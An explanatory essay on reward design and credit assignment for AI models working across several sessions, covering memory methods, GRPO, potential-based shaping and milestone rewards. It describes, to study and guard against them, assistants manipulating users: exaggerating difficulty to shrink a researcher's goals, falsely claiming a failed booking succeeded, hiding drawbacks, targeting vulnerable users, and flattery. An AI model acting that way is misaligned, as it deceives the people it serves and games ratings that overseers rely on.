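The used memory's value rises by αδ, where α sets the speed of learning. Its parents' values rise by αδ times γλ, their parents' by αδ times (γλ)², and so on. Suppose Wednesday's assistant reads only Tuesday's note and the task succeeds, so R = 1. If Tuesday's note and its parent, Monday's note, both have a value of 0.5, the new memory also starts at 0.5, the average of its parents. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, δ is 0.95. Tuesday's note rises by 0.095 and Monday's by 0.068, even though Wednesday's assistant didn't read Monday's note.

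Credit fades with the number of links in the chain, not with time. A note that goes unused for a month loses no credit, which suits projects with long breaks. But the links record only which notes the agent retrieved. A note that it retrieved and ignored also gets credit, and if both notes started with equal values, it gets as much as the one that solved the problem.

MemQ's average success rate on new tasks was 2.5 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method across five benchmarks of coding, tool use and other interactive tasks. The model's weights stay frozen, so the agent gets better at choosing old notes but doesn't learn to write better ones. Memory-R2 does train the agent to write notes, so a developer could combine the two methods, using MemQ's links in place of the evidence labels that a real project lacks, though neither paper tests this.

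### Noise and computing costs

Longer training attempts take more computing time, but that may not be the main obstacle. Li and colleagues used 1,472 GPU-hours to train their larger model on 11,092 attempts, which is about 8 GPU-minutes per attempt. Each attempt involved about 40,000 generated tokens. A simulated project with three sessions of that size might need three times as much computing time.

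When attempts differ in length, GRPO can't compute an advantage until the slowest one in the group has finished, and by then the model may have changed. Li and colleagues avoid the wait by making one attempt per task and relying on the critic. Cursor instead loads new weights partway through an attempt, so the later tokens come from a more recent model. With this method, an attempt at a long project could contain work by several versions of the assistant.

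A crash late in an attempt can also waste all the work before it. Cursor saves snapshots of the coding environment so that training can resume without replaying that work. Its platform can also copy a running environment, including its files and memory. That would be enough to rerun Tuesday's coding work from an identical start, as Memory-R2 does with its memories. Cursor plans further work on algorithms that can use a "longer term training signal", but the report gives no results from training across separate user sessions.

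A shared reward credits bad steps in good projects, and more computing power doesn't fix this. Suppose four attempts at the researcher's project are compared. Two are quick, and each gets a reward of 1.8. The other two are documented. One goes smoothly and gets 2.6. In the other, the assistant overwrites a correct note on Tuesday, which lowers the reward by 0.2 to 2.4. The group average is 2.15, so every token in the 2.4 attempt gets an advantage of +0.25, including those that overwrote the note. Careful decisions in a quick attempt get −0.35.

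These errors also cancel out over enough groups if overwriting is equally common in both kinds of project. As with delayed outcomes, each added session raises the number of groups needed. A critic can reduce the problem if its estimate of future reward drops when the note disappears. Developers can also penalize mistakes directly, but only those they have thought of in advance. Composer 2, for example, loses reward if it creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished.

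### Users who can't respond

None of these experiments lets the assistant's work change what the user asks for next. Because Memory-R2 uses recorded conversations, a speaker who dislikes long reports says the same thing in later sessions whether or not the model remembered that preference, and can't become impatient, grateful or willing to settle for less.

Liao and colleagues build the same restriction into MemQ's mathematics by assuming that the agent's actions and memory can't affect the distribution of the next task. They consider this assumption suitable for benchmarks, independent requests and tasks that someone else schedules. It doesn't fit the researcher, whose request on Tuesday depends on what happened on Monday.

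The coding and search experiments fix the goal in a simpler way. Wu and colleagues show the agent the original question again after every summary, and Zhang and colleagues keep the original task unchanged. Li and colleagues tell the agent to carry on after a summary without asking further questions. The reward then depends on hidden tests or a known answer. An agent that misremembers the goal loses reward, and it can't persuade anyone to accept a different goal.

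These restrictions make the experiments easier to run and their results easier to interpret. But because of them, a good result shows only that reward can train a model to save and use information across contexts or sessions. A developer could replace the transcripts with a simulated user who reacts to the assistant, but the test would be only as good as its simulation of how people change their minds.

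With a real researcher, Monday's work can raise Wednesday's rating by leaving better code and notes or by changing what the researcher wants by Wednesday. The term g₁R₃, which the longer horizon restores, includes both effects. Memory-R2's evidence labels, MemQ's links and a shared final reward all help trace credit back to Monday, but none of them separates the two effects.

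## How longer horizons can reward changing the user's goals

Besides doing quick work or documented work on Monday, the assistant can make the researcher easier to please. Suppose the researcher wants a tool that compares age groups and tests whether the differences could be due to chance. On Monday the assistant exaggerates how hard this is and talks the researcher into a tool that only reports averages. The smaller tool takes little work, and the researcher, who no longer wants more, gives it full marks on Tuesday and Wednesday. Judged by the researcher's original brief, each of those sessions is worth only 0.3.

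| Monday's approach | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Project | Project by the original brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Documented | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Steering | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Training on the whole project now teaches the assistant to steer, the option that serves the original brief worst. Continuation values don't help, because an accurate estimate after steering is 2.0, which again brings the total to 2.8. With a session cut, steering earns only 0.8 on Monday, the same as documentation and less than quick work, so the assistant learns to hurry instead.

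The steering may take a while to show. If a GRPO group contains one attempt of each kind, the average is 2.4, so documentation scores 0.2 above it and steering 0.4. Both become more common at first, so a developer who checked only early training would see documentation improving. Once the quick attempts have disappeared, a group of two documented and two steering attempts averages 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each documented attempt gets an advantage of −1.

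No value of the discount factor γ makes documentation the best option either. Steering scores higher than documentation by 0.1 × (γ + γ²), which is positive whenever later sessions have any weight. The quick approach scores highest when γ is below about 0.26, and steering scores highest above that.

### A model of users who change

Goal shaping is assistant behaviour that changes what the user wants from the project, for better or worse. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has no place for it, since it assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the model to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

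- a set of states s, such as the condition of the code and notes
- a set of "cognitive states" θ, which cover anything that affects the user's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions a
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state of the work and of the user
- a reward R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ, which is how a user in that cognitive state would evaluate the step.

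Users in different cognitive states can evaluate the same work differently. Before steering, the researcher would give Tuesday's table of averages 0.3, and afterwards they give it 1.0. A developer who adds up ratings as they arrive is maximizing what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, in which the user's state of mind at each step, θₜ, determines that step's reward:

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

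The 2.8 for steering is a sum of this kind. It adds one rating the researcher gave when they wanted comparisons to two they gave after they no longer did, as though their goals had stayed the same.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the assistant with one that does nothing. The user's cognitive state may still change with the inactive assistant, and the probabilities of the paths that state could take make up the "natural reward evolution". A policy influences the user if it changes these probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the user.

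In the researcher's project, steering scores higher than any other option, so there is an influence incentive (assuming that documentation leaves the researcher's goals as they would otherwise have been). If steering scored 2.6, it would tie with documentation and there would be no incentive by this definition, although training might still produce steering by chance.

The definition is deliberately broad. It includes changes that are only side effects of scoring well, and it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Applying it also requires knowing what would have happened without the assistant. A researcher working alone might have found the statistics difficult and settled for averages too. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline is hard to establish in practice, and think developers should be more cautious about influence when it is especially hard to establish.

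### Why influence pays over a long enough horizon

The main example is about Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. The rewards are as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

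Over two steps, showing Bob the content both times earns −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing it every time earns 100, and doing nothing earns 30. For horizons of three or more steps, the highest-reward policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way, even though he objected strongly at the start.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this arithmetic. It applies under these conditions:

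- The user has two possible cognitive states, uninfluenced and influenced, and starts uninfluenced.
- The number of states and actions is finite, and each action has one certain result.
- The user changes only if the assistant takes a particular action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
- The change is permanent.
- Some policy earns a higher long-run average reward from the influenced user than any policy without influence earns from the uninfluenced user. In symbols, r̄(with influence) − r̄(best without) > ε, for some ε above zero.

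Real-time reward then creates an influence incentive for any sufficiently long horizon, because influence lowers reward once but raises it at every later step. Suppose the researcher resents being talked down, so steering earns only 0.3 on Monday instead of 0.8. Steering loses 0.5 once and gains 0.1 in each later session, so it earns more in total than documentation in projects of seven or more sessions. A larger initial loss only raises the number of sessions needed.

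Real users rarely meet these conditions exactly. People can change back, as Bob does when the system stops, and the effect of any action on someone's mind is uncertain. The theorem also doesn't establish that training will find the best policy. But it does show that a large penalty when the system influences the user isn't enough by itself if later ratings are even slightly higher and the project lasts long enough.

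Carroll and colleagues argue that even if the steered researcher really is satisfied, treating 2.8 as the right score requires ratings from a person's earlier and later selves to be on a common scale, which philosophers dispute. They also construct a case that is harder to defend, in which an uninfluenced user gives 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it exerts influence, while an influenced user gives 25 and 20. Either user would always prefer that the system do nothing. Yet over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the user twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by making the user a more generous rater, and an assistant that lowered the researcher's standards would gain in the same way.

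### What a short horizon hides

Theorem 1 might suggest keeping horizons as short as possible. Carroll and colleagues reject that conclusion, because a longer horizon affects influence in three ways:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes three conversations to change the researcher's mind, training that looks only one conversation ahead can't carry out the whole plan.
- It makes slow influence worthwhile, as it does with Bob.
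- It reveals long-term costs. Clickbait gets an immediate click, but the user then loses trust in the recommendations and clicks less. A system that looks one step ahead shows clickbait, while one that looks further ahead shows proper news.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The equivalent of clickbait for an assistant would be telling the researcher on Monday that a flawed plan is excellent. Under a session cut, where credit stops at the end of each session, this praise raises Monday's rating and isn't penalized when the plan fails on Wednesday.

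OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made its model GPT-4o flatter its users. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The short horizon was probably not the only cause, since Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying the changes also weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. *Position* (2026), a paper on users' well-being, argues that commercial pressure makes the problem worse, because companies can easily measure whether users are satisfied now but rarely measure how they fare later.

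A longer horizon could also reveal the harm from steering. Suppose that a month later a reviewer asks for the comparison between age groups, and the researcher rates the tool a fourth time. If documentation is rated 0.9 and steering 0.2, the totals become 3.5 and 3.0, so documentation has the higher total. But the rating will reflect the harm only if the researcher discovers the loss and still cares about it. If the researcher never goes back to the original goal, a longer horizon adds more satisfied ratings.

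Neither lengthening nor shortening the horizon is therefore always safe. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which one kind of influence is impossible over one step, possible but not worthwhile over two to five steps, and worthwhile over 6 to 15 steps. At 16 steps it stops being worthwhile. They also describe a hypothetical recommender where a longer horizon removes the incentive for clickbait but makes it worthwhile to get users addicted. If the episode has a fixed end, though, the best policy shows news until the last step and then clickbait, because there is no later trust to lose. This is the same problem as the hopping robot's "photo finish", and a continuation value at the end would prevent it.

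### How incentives get past a session cut

A cautious developer might keep the session cut and accept hurried work. That protects against steering only if the cut works. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that improve their results by changing the data or users they meet next. It calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. A present incentive is "hidden" until it is revealed. A session cut hides the incentive to steer but leaves it present, because the steered researcher still gives higher ratings on Tuesday. A change elsewhere in training can reveal it.

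For Monday's steering to raise later ratings, its effect has to last overnight. It can last in saved memory, in a handoff note that records the smaller goal as the brief, or in the researcher's changed mind. Suppose that a developer logs Tuesday sessions from two versions of the assistant, one that steers whenever it can and one that never does. Users of the steering version arrive on Tuesday content with less and rate the day at 1.0, while the others give 0.9. If the developer trains the next model to imitate the best-rated Tuesday sessions, the model will copy the steering version's habits. This happens without any reward passing between days, because the users' changed goals carry over. In Krueger and colleagues' game, an agent either takes a reward now or gives a larger one to its later self. The same kind of correlation explains why Q-learning sometimes taught agents to give there.

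Selection among models is another route. In population-based training, several learners train in parallel, and the system periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. When Krueger and colleagues added this to policy-gradient training in the same game, many agents learned to give, although each agent's training still ignored future rewards. Larger populations and more frequent selection made giving more likely. Selection had this effect even when it took place after every step, so a developer can't rule out the problem by selecting more often.

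They then simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it puts at the top. With selection, the recommender learned to predict clicks faster, and its users' interests also changed faster and by a larger amount. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak model can pass a test for this effect that a stronger model would fail.

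Companies that make assistants also select among models. OpenAI compares candidates in A/B tests on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Before the GPT-4o update, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company released it because of good A/B results. If each user keeps the same version throughout such a test, a version that steers users' goals will be rated by users it has already changed, and their ratings will help it win. The selection pressure from one such choice may be weak, but a company that often releases new models will repeat it many times.

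Krueger and colleagues tried to block this route by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits whichever one comes next. This "context swapping" nearly eliminated giving in the simple game, though in some settings agents still gave as much as 20% of the time, and it did not work well in the news simulation. With assistants, the researcher would get a different version of the assistant every day, which would also make the project harder to continue.

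Cutting the horizon can also fail when the system is repeatedly retrained. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that predicts a long-term result for each option, such as the total time a user will spend watching in that session, and picks the option with the best prediction. It never plans ahead, but if the developer repeatedly deploys it, collects new data and retrains the predictor, the process can converge on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

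Suppose that a developer predicts the total of all three ratings. At first, when the assistant steers the researcher on Monday, it still builds the full tool afterward. The changed researcher finds that tool excessive, so the total is 2.2 and the predictions don't favor steering. After another round, the assistant has learned to build the smaller tool on Tuesday. The total in the new data is 2.8, and steering on Monday now has the highest predicted total. The longest-term result the developer measures sets the effective horizon. Carroll and colleagues' proof requires accurate predictions, and they caution that real users change for other reasons and that real systems are messier, so the process may stop well short of the optimum.

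This route is becoming more relevant. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a growing body of research that trains released models on users' reactions. The horizon lengthens if the developer also trains on whether users return the following week.

### Good advice also changes goals

People learn what they want as they work on a project. Suppose on Monday the assistant counts the survey responses and finds only nine people in the oldest age group. It explains that a comparison would show very little, and the researcher decides that averages are enough. The ratings could again be 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, and the total measured against the original brief could again be 1.4. This assistant has done its job, but its scores would then be identical to those of the assistant that exaggerated.

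In Carroll and colleagues' second example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once it does, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Her rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, so no rule based only on rewards and transitions can give the answer they want in both cases. Adding information to the model, such as whether the system told the truth, could distinguish the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could ever collect everything relevant.

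Holding the researcher to the original brief would be the opposite mistake. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep track of preferences that change with events in a user's life, points out that scoring by an old preference means using "a reward the user no longer holds". Krueger and colleagues distinguish an assistant with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The second might keep quiet about the nine responses so that the researcher doesn't change the plan. Krueger and colleagues prefer the first, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

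*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. It treats change as natural and focuses mainly on large or rapid shifts that the system drives, especially if they leave the person worse off. Such limits might protect Bob, but they suit projects less well. A researcher who learns that the data can't support the analysis should change the goal within minutes, while an assistant could trim a goal over ten sessions and stay below any daily limit.

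Even detecting a change in a user's goals is difficult. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts a model to a user from their past sessions, assumes that a user's corrections usually aim to improve the next reply. It warns that a follow-up may instead move the task forward, and that the user's goals may have changed. For example, a user who writes "Just give me the averages" could be correcting the last reply, moving on to the next step, or pursuing a new goal.

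The conversation is better evidence than the rating because a reviewer can check whether the assistant gave true reasons and whether it left out anything that would have changed the researcher's decision. The assistant exaggerated the difficulty of the statistics in the steering case, while in the legitimate case anyone can verify that there were nine responses.

### Experiments on trained manipulation

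*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on users' ratings would produce manipulation. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model went on to the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

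One of their four settings closely resembles the steering option. A user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should make the trip. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The assistant stopped lying but now discouraged users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It couldn't complete the task, so it tried to change what the user wanted, and the filter caught this less reliably than lying.

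In a second setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The reward came from a later turn, as it does with steering. Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic.

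Another test simulated a therapy service in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who looked at average behaviour would see almost nothing wrong. Mixing in safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was.

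These results are good evidence that manipulation can emerge without anyone training for it, and it also emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But the conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of longer horizons. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than the short runs. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve, but they didn't test that prediction.

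Some later work uses real users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 method called RLUF, which trains on a prediction of whether users will react positively. RLUF improved results in a live product but also gave the model an incentive to exploit the reward. The 2026 paper's method instead predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, so developers can see which one the model is exploiting and penalize it.

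Other experiments include changing preferences but don't let the assistant cause the changes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained a model through 1,500 interactions with a simulated user and introduced a new preference every 500 interactions. The model learned each one while keeping the earlier ones. This tests whether an assistant can follow a user's changing wishes, as it must over a long project, but the assistant had no way to make the user easier to please.

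None of these experiments involved a project that a user returned to over several sessions. The closest to the researcher's situation is the two-turn booking conversation, but its users had no overnight break in which to reconsider.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that current training methods ignore how people's preferences may deteriorate over long periods, and recommends turning long-term measurements of users into rewards or constraints. These measurements could reveal harm that isn't visible in a single session. But if they measure the user's satisfaction, they will also reward an assistant for changing what satisfies the user.

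## Rewards for subgoals reached at checkpoints

A reward for the whole project pays the assistant for anything that raises later ratings, including a change in what the researcher wants. With a checkpoint reward, the developer pays for something narrower and pays sooner. The payment goes to a subgoal reached, or to the state of the work at a set point such as the end of a session. A developer has to make four choices, which in the researcher's project might look like this:

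- What to check: whether the cleaning tests pass, and whether the handoff note records how the data marks missing answers.
- Who or what checks it: a program runs the tests, and a model or a person reads the note.
- When to pay: on Monday evening.
- Which actions receive the reward: everything the assistant did on Monday, or only the writing of the note.

If only the note's tokens receive the reward, the assistant has no reason to write tests in the morning for the note to report. A reward on Monday evening arrives before the session ends, so the developer can keep the cut between sessions and still reward work that helps on Wednesday.

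### Paying for changes in a score

An extra reward can easily teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides give the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions, with a goal beyond the last one. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the developer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. If it does this for long enough, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

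Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this side effect. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and pays for each step from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With no discounting, a move forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a move back now subtracts 3, so the added rewards cancel out when the bicycle goes back and forth.

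The method never changes which policy is best. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With the added payments, it becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The same amount comes off every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. Nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal for the same reason. The condition is also necessary, in the sense that, as *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* explains, any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the developer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too.)

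A potential can include subgoals. Ng and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. With n flags collected, and t as an estimate of the number of steps to the goal, the potential was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

If t is 40, each new flag raises Φ by 8. The agent learned substantially faster with such potentials.

With no discounting, the intermediate scores cancel, so the checkpoint rewards add up to the final Φ minus the initial Φ. Suppose the researcher's project scores 0 on Monday morning, 0.2 when the data loads, 0.6 when the tests pass and 0.9 when the note is finished. The rewards are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. If the assistant breaks the tests and then repairs them, it loses 0.4 and regains it.

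### The score on Monday evening

Without discounting, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero when the episode ends. If the episode is the whole project, the checkpoint rewards then add up to the negative of the starting potential, which no action can change. These rewards can speed up learning, but whether documentation is worth writing still depends on its later ratings.

If Monday is the whole episode, setting Φ to zero on Monday evening would defeat the purpose. The payments would again add up to the same amount for every attempt, and the assistant would learn to hurry. The developer has to leave the final score in place, so that Monday earns

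R₁ + Φ(S₁) − Φ(S₀)

The starting score Φ(S₀) is the same for every attempt, so it doesn't affect how attempts compare. That leaves the earlier repair for interrupted episodes, with Φ(S₁) in place of the continuation value V(S₁). The subgoal rewards now change which approach is best, as the developer wants, but the guarantee no longer protects against a bad score, so the repair works only as well as Φ estimates later reward.

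Suppose a checker scores Monday's handoff from 0 to 1, and the developer multiplies the score by a weight w. Documented work scores 0.9 and quick work scores 0.3.

| Monday's approach | Monday's rating | Handoff score | Total at w = 0.5 | Project return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.8 |
| Documented | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 2.6 |

Documented work scores higher when 0.8 + 0.9w exceeds 1.0 + 0.3w, which happens when w is above one third. At w = 0.5, its lead is only 0.1. If the checker slightly overrated the quick handoff, giving it 0.5 instead of 0.3, the two approaches would tie. A weight of 5/3 would reproduce the true gap of 0.8 between the project returns and leave more room for such errors.

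A very large weight causes a different problem by rewarding too much work on the handoff note. Suppose the assistant could spend most of Monday polishing the note, for a rating of 0.5 and a perfect handoff score of 1, while the later sessions go no better than after ordinary documentation. The project return would be 2.3, less than the 2.6 for documented work, but polishing would earn more reward once w exceeded 3.

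On Tuesday, the developer should reward the change in the handoff score since Monday, not the score itself. Otherwise, Tuesday's reward would count Monday's note a second time.

### Where milestones come from

Most research on checkpoint rewards for language agents concerns milestones within a single task. Three methods from 2026 find them in different ways.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose BEACON in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. It identifies milestones from what the environment reports. In ALFWorld's household tasks, picking up or heating an object counts as a milestone. In the simulated shop WebShop, opening a page closer to the right product counts. ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, reports completed subgoals directly. The action that reaches a milestone gets the full milestone reward, and each earlier action, back to the previous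 milestone, gets 95% as much as the next one, so an action ten steps earlier gets about 60% of the full reward. BEACON compares each action's reward with the average for attempts that reached the same milestone, then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole task.

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding et al., 2026) uses a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write the subgoals for each web task and check which ones the agent has completed. If the task is to open the first item on a to-do list, the subgoals are to log in, find the list, review it and open the item. The method, MiRA, converts these checks into a progress score between 0 and 1. Suppose a task has three subgoals, the agent completes the first two at steps 2 and 4, and the task ends at step 9. Progress is then 1/3 at step 2, 2/3 at step 4 and 1 at step 9, rising linearly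 in between. A separate network learns to predict this score, and each step earns a reward proportional to the change in the predicted score.

This closely resembles potential-based shaping. But the network keeps learning while the agent trains, so the potential changes, and Wang, Gooding and colleagues accept that they lose the strict guarantee of potential-based shaping.

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) merges eight attempts at the same task into one map of states and looks for states associated with success. It needs neither reports of subgoals nor a second model. If half of all attempts succeed, but three quarters of those that pass through a certain state do, that state gets a higher score as a possible milestone. The score also rises if the step into that state led to success more often than other steps from the same place. The method treats a state as a trap if only failed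 attempts visit it, and they do so repeatedly. It rewards steps towards milestones and penalises steps towards traps.

MileGPO doesn't penalize moving away from a milestone, so, as Qian and colleagues point out, its rule is not potential-based shaping. In principle, an agent could earn repeated rewards by moving away from a milestone and back again, as in the bicycle example, although the result of the whole task still counts towards each action's advantage.

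### How much the milestones helped

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The baseline is GRPO for BEACON, the same method without the progress score for MiRA, and GraphGPO for MileGPO. GraphGPO credits each step according to how close it comes to a successful end. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on realistic websites. MiRA's model has 12 billion parameters, and the others have 1.5 billion.

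| Method | Test | Comparison | With milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON | ALFWorld | 72.8 | 91.4 |
| BEACON | WebShop | 56.8 | 75.6 |
| BEACON | ScienceWorld | 21.1 | 45.3 |
| MiRA | WebArena-Lite | about 35 | 43.0 |
| MileGPO | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| MileGPO | WebShop | 74.8 | 78.6 |

BEACON's gains are the largest, and it is fairly clear that they arise because BEACON can learn from the part of a failed attempt that went well. Late in GRPO training on ALFWorld, 39% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and GRPO gives these attempts the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with BEACON solved 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.7% of WebShop tasks, compared with 91.4% and 73.8% for the hindsight method HCAPO at the same size.

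Some of the figures should be treated with caution. Wang, Yan and colleagues trained with a single random seed and evaluated each model on 128 samples. Their most striking result is on long ALFWorld tasks, where success rose from 53.5% to 92.9%. But the scores for long tasks are identical to those for tasks that involve finding two objects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of task type. MiRA did much better than WebRL, an earlier method, on GitLab, a site for managing code (56.7% against 43.3%), but no better on map tasks. MileGPO's gain over GraphGPO on WebShop depends on which GraphGPO score is used. GraphGPO solved 74.8% when Qian and colleagues reran it, but its developers had reported 78.7%, which is no worse than MileGPO's score.

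Results depend heavily on the choice of milestones, and unreliable milestones can be worse than none. When Wang, Yan and colleagues replaced BEACON's milestones with arbitrary points in each attempt, ALFWorld success fell to 74.2%, barely better than GRPO. Leaving out half of the real milestones lowered it less, to 82.8%. When Qian and colleagues had MileGPO treat all its candidate milestones as equally reliable and skip the comparison between steps, it scored 89.7% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, slightly below GraphGPO on both.

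The experiment closest to a checkpoint reward under a session cut removed BEACON's whole-task advantage term, so no action got credit for anything after the next milestone. Success on ALFWorld fell sharply to 23.4%, because training could reinforce actions that reached milestones even when the task failed. On WebShop, success was 67.9%, still well above GRPO, because reaching the milestones there usually leads to a correct purchase. Whether checkpoint rewards can work alone seems to depend on how closely the checkpoints track the final result.

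Wang, Gooding and colleagues suggest withdrawing subgoal rewards gradually, so that the finished policy depends on the real task. This makes sense as long as a reward for the final result remains. Under a session cut, withdrawing the handoff reward would leave only Monday's rating, and training would favor the quick approach again.

### Milestones that miss the difference

The goal in these experiments is fixed from the start, and most milestones are changes visible to an observer. Monday's documentation is harder to capture with such milestones. BEACON assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly matters. In the researcher's project, the quick and the documented approach both reach the milestone "the data loads correctly" and differ only in how they get there, but that difference determines how Wednesday's work goes.

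BEACON's rule would even favour the quick approach between milestones. If the milestone reward is 1, a stretch of 10 steps earns an average of 0.80 per step, while a stretch of 30 earns 0.52, so an assistant that spends extra steps on tests lowers its average reward. Tests and notes carry over from one stretch to the next, and Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption holds less well when resources do so.

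MileGPO would run into a different problem because it requires many attempts to pass through the same states. In ALFWorld and WebShop, about 74% of steps start from a state that several attempts share, but two conversations with a researcher would almost never reach exactly the same state.

### A reward for the note itself

A developer can also score the handoff note directly. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for notes about how a user likes to work. Each simulated user has three preferences, such as wanting the main points at the end of a reply. The user keeps a draft answer to a problem and improves it only when the assistant's reply is both helpful and in the preferred style. Otherwise, the user spends the turn repeating the preference. After the session, the assistant writes a note to a memory that it can read in later sessions.

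Training the note-writing works as follows:

1. The model reads a finished conversation and writes several notes about it.
2. A judge model compares each note with the messages in which the user insisted on a preference.
3. A note scores well if it covers all those preferences and invents none. It also gets some reward for following the required format.
4. GRPO updates the model from these scores.

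Mehri and colleagues tested assistants with 100 simulated users, each of whom had 20 sessions in each of five task sets on mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine. That makes 10,000 sessions for each assistant. The results for a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, were:

| Version | Task success | Corrections by the user per session |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 36.21% | 2.67 |
| Memory, before training | 35.18% | 2.62 |
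| Memory, after training | 39.64% | 2.01 |

Memory lowered one model's task success by 1.03 percentage points before training and raised it by 3.43 points afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain from memory rose from 1.47 to 2.71 points. Both models were trained by imitation before reinforcement learning, and the main results don't separate the two stages, so the checkpoint reward may explain only part of the improvement.

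The reward measures what the note covers, not whether the next session succeeds, so a note can be scored immediately without simulating another session. The results suggest that coverage works as a stand-in for usefulness here, though the two aren't the same. Mehri and colleagues also gave some assistants the exact list of each user's preferences, expecting this to set an upper limit on performance. Assistants that built up their own memory did nearly as well and sometimes better, apparently because their notes also recorded when a preference applied and how to satisfy it.

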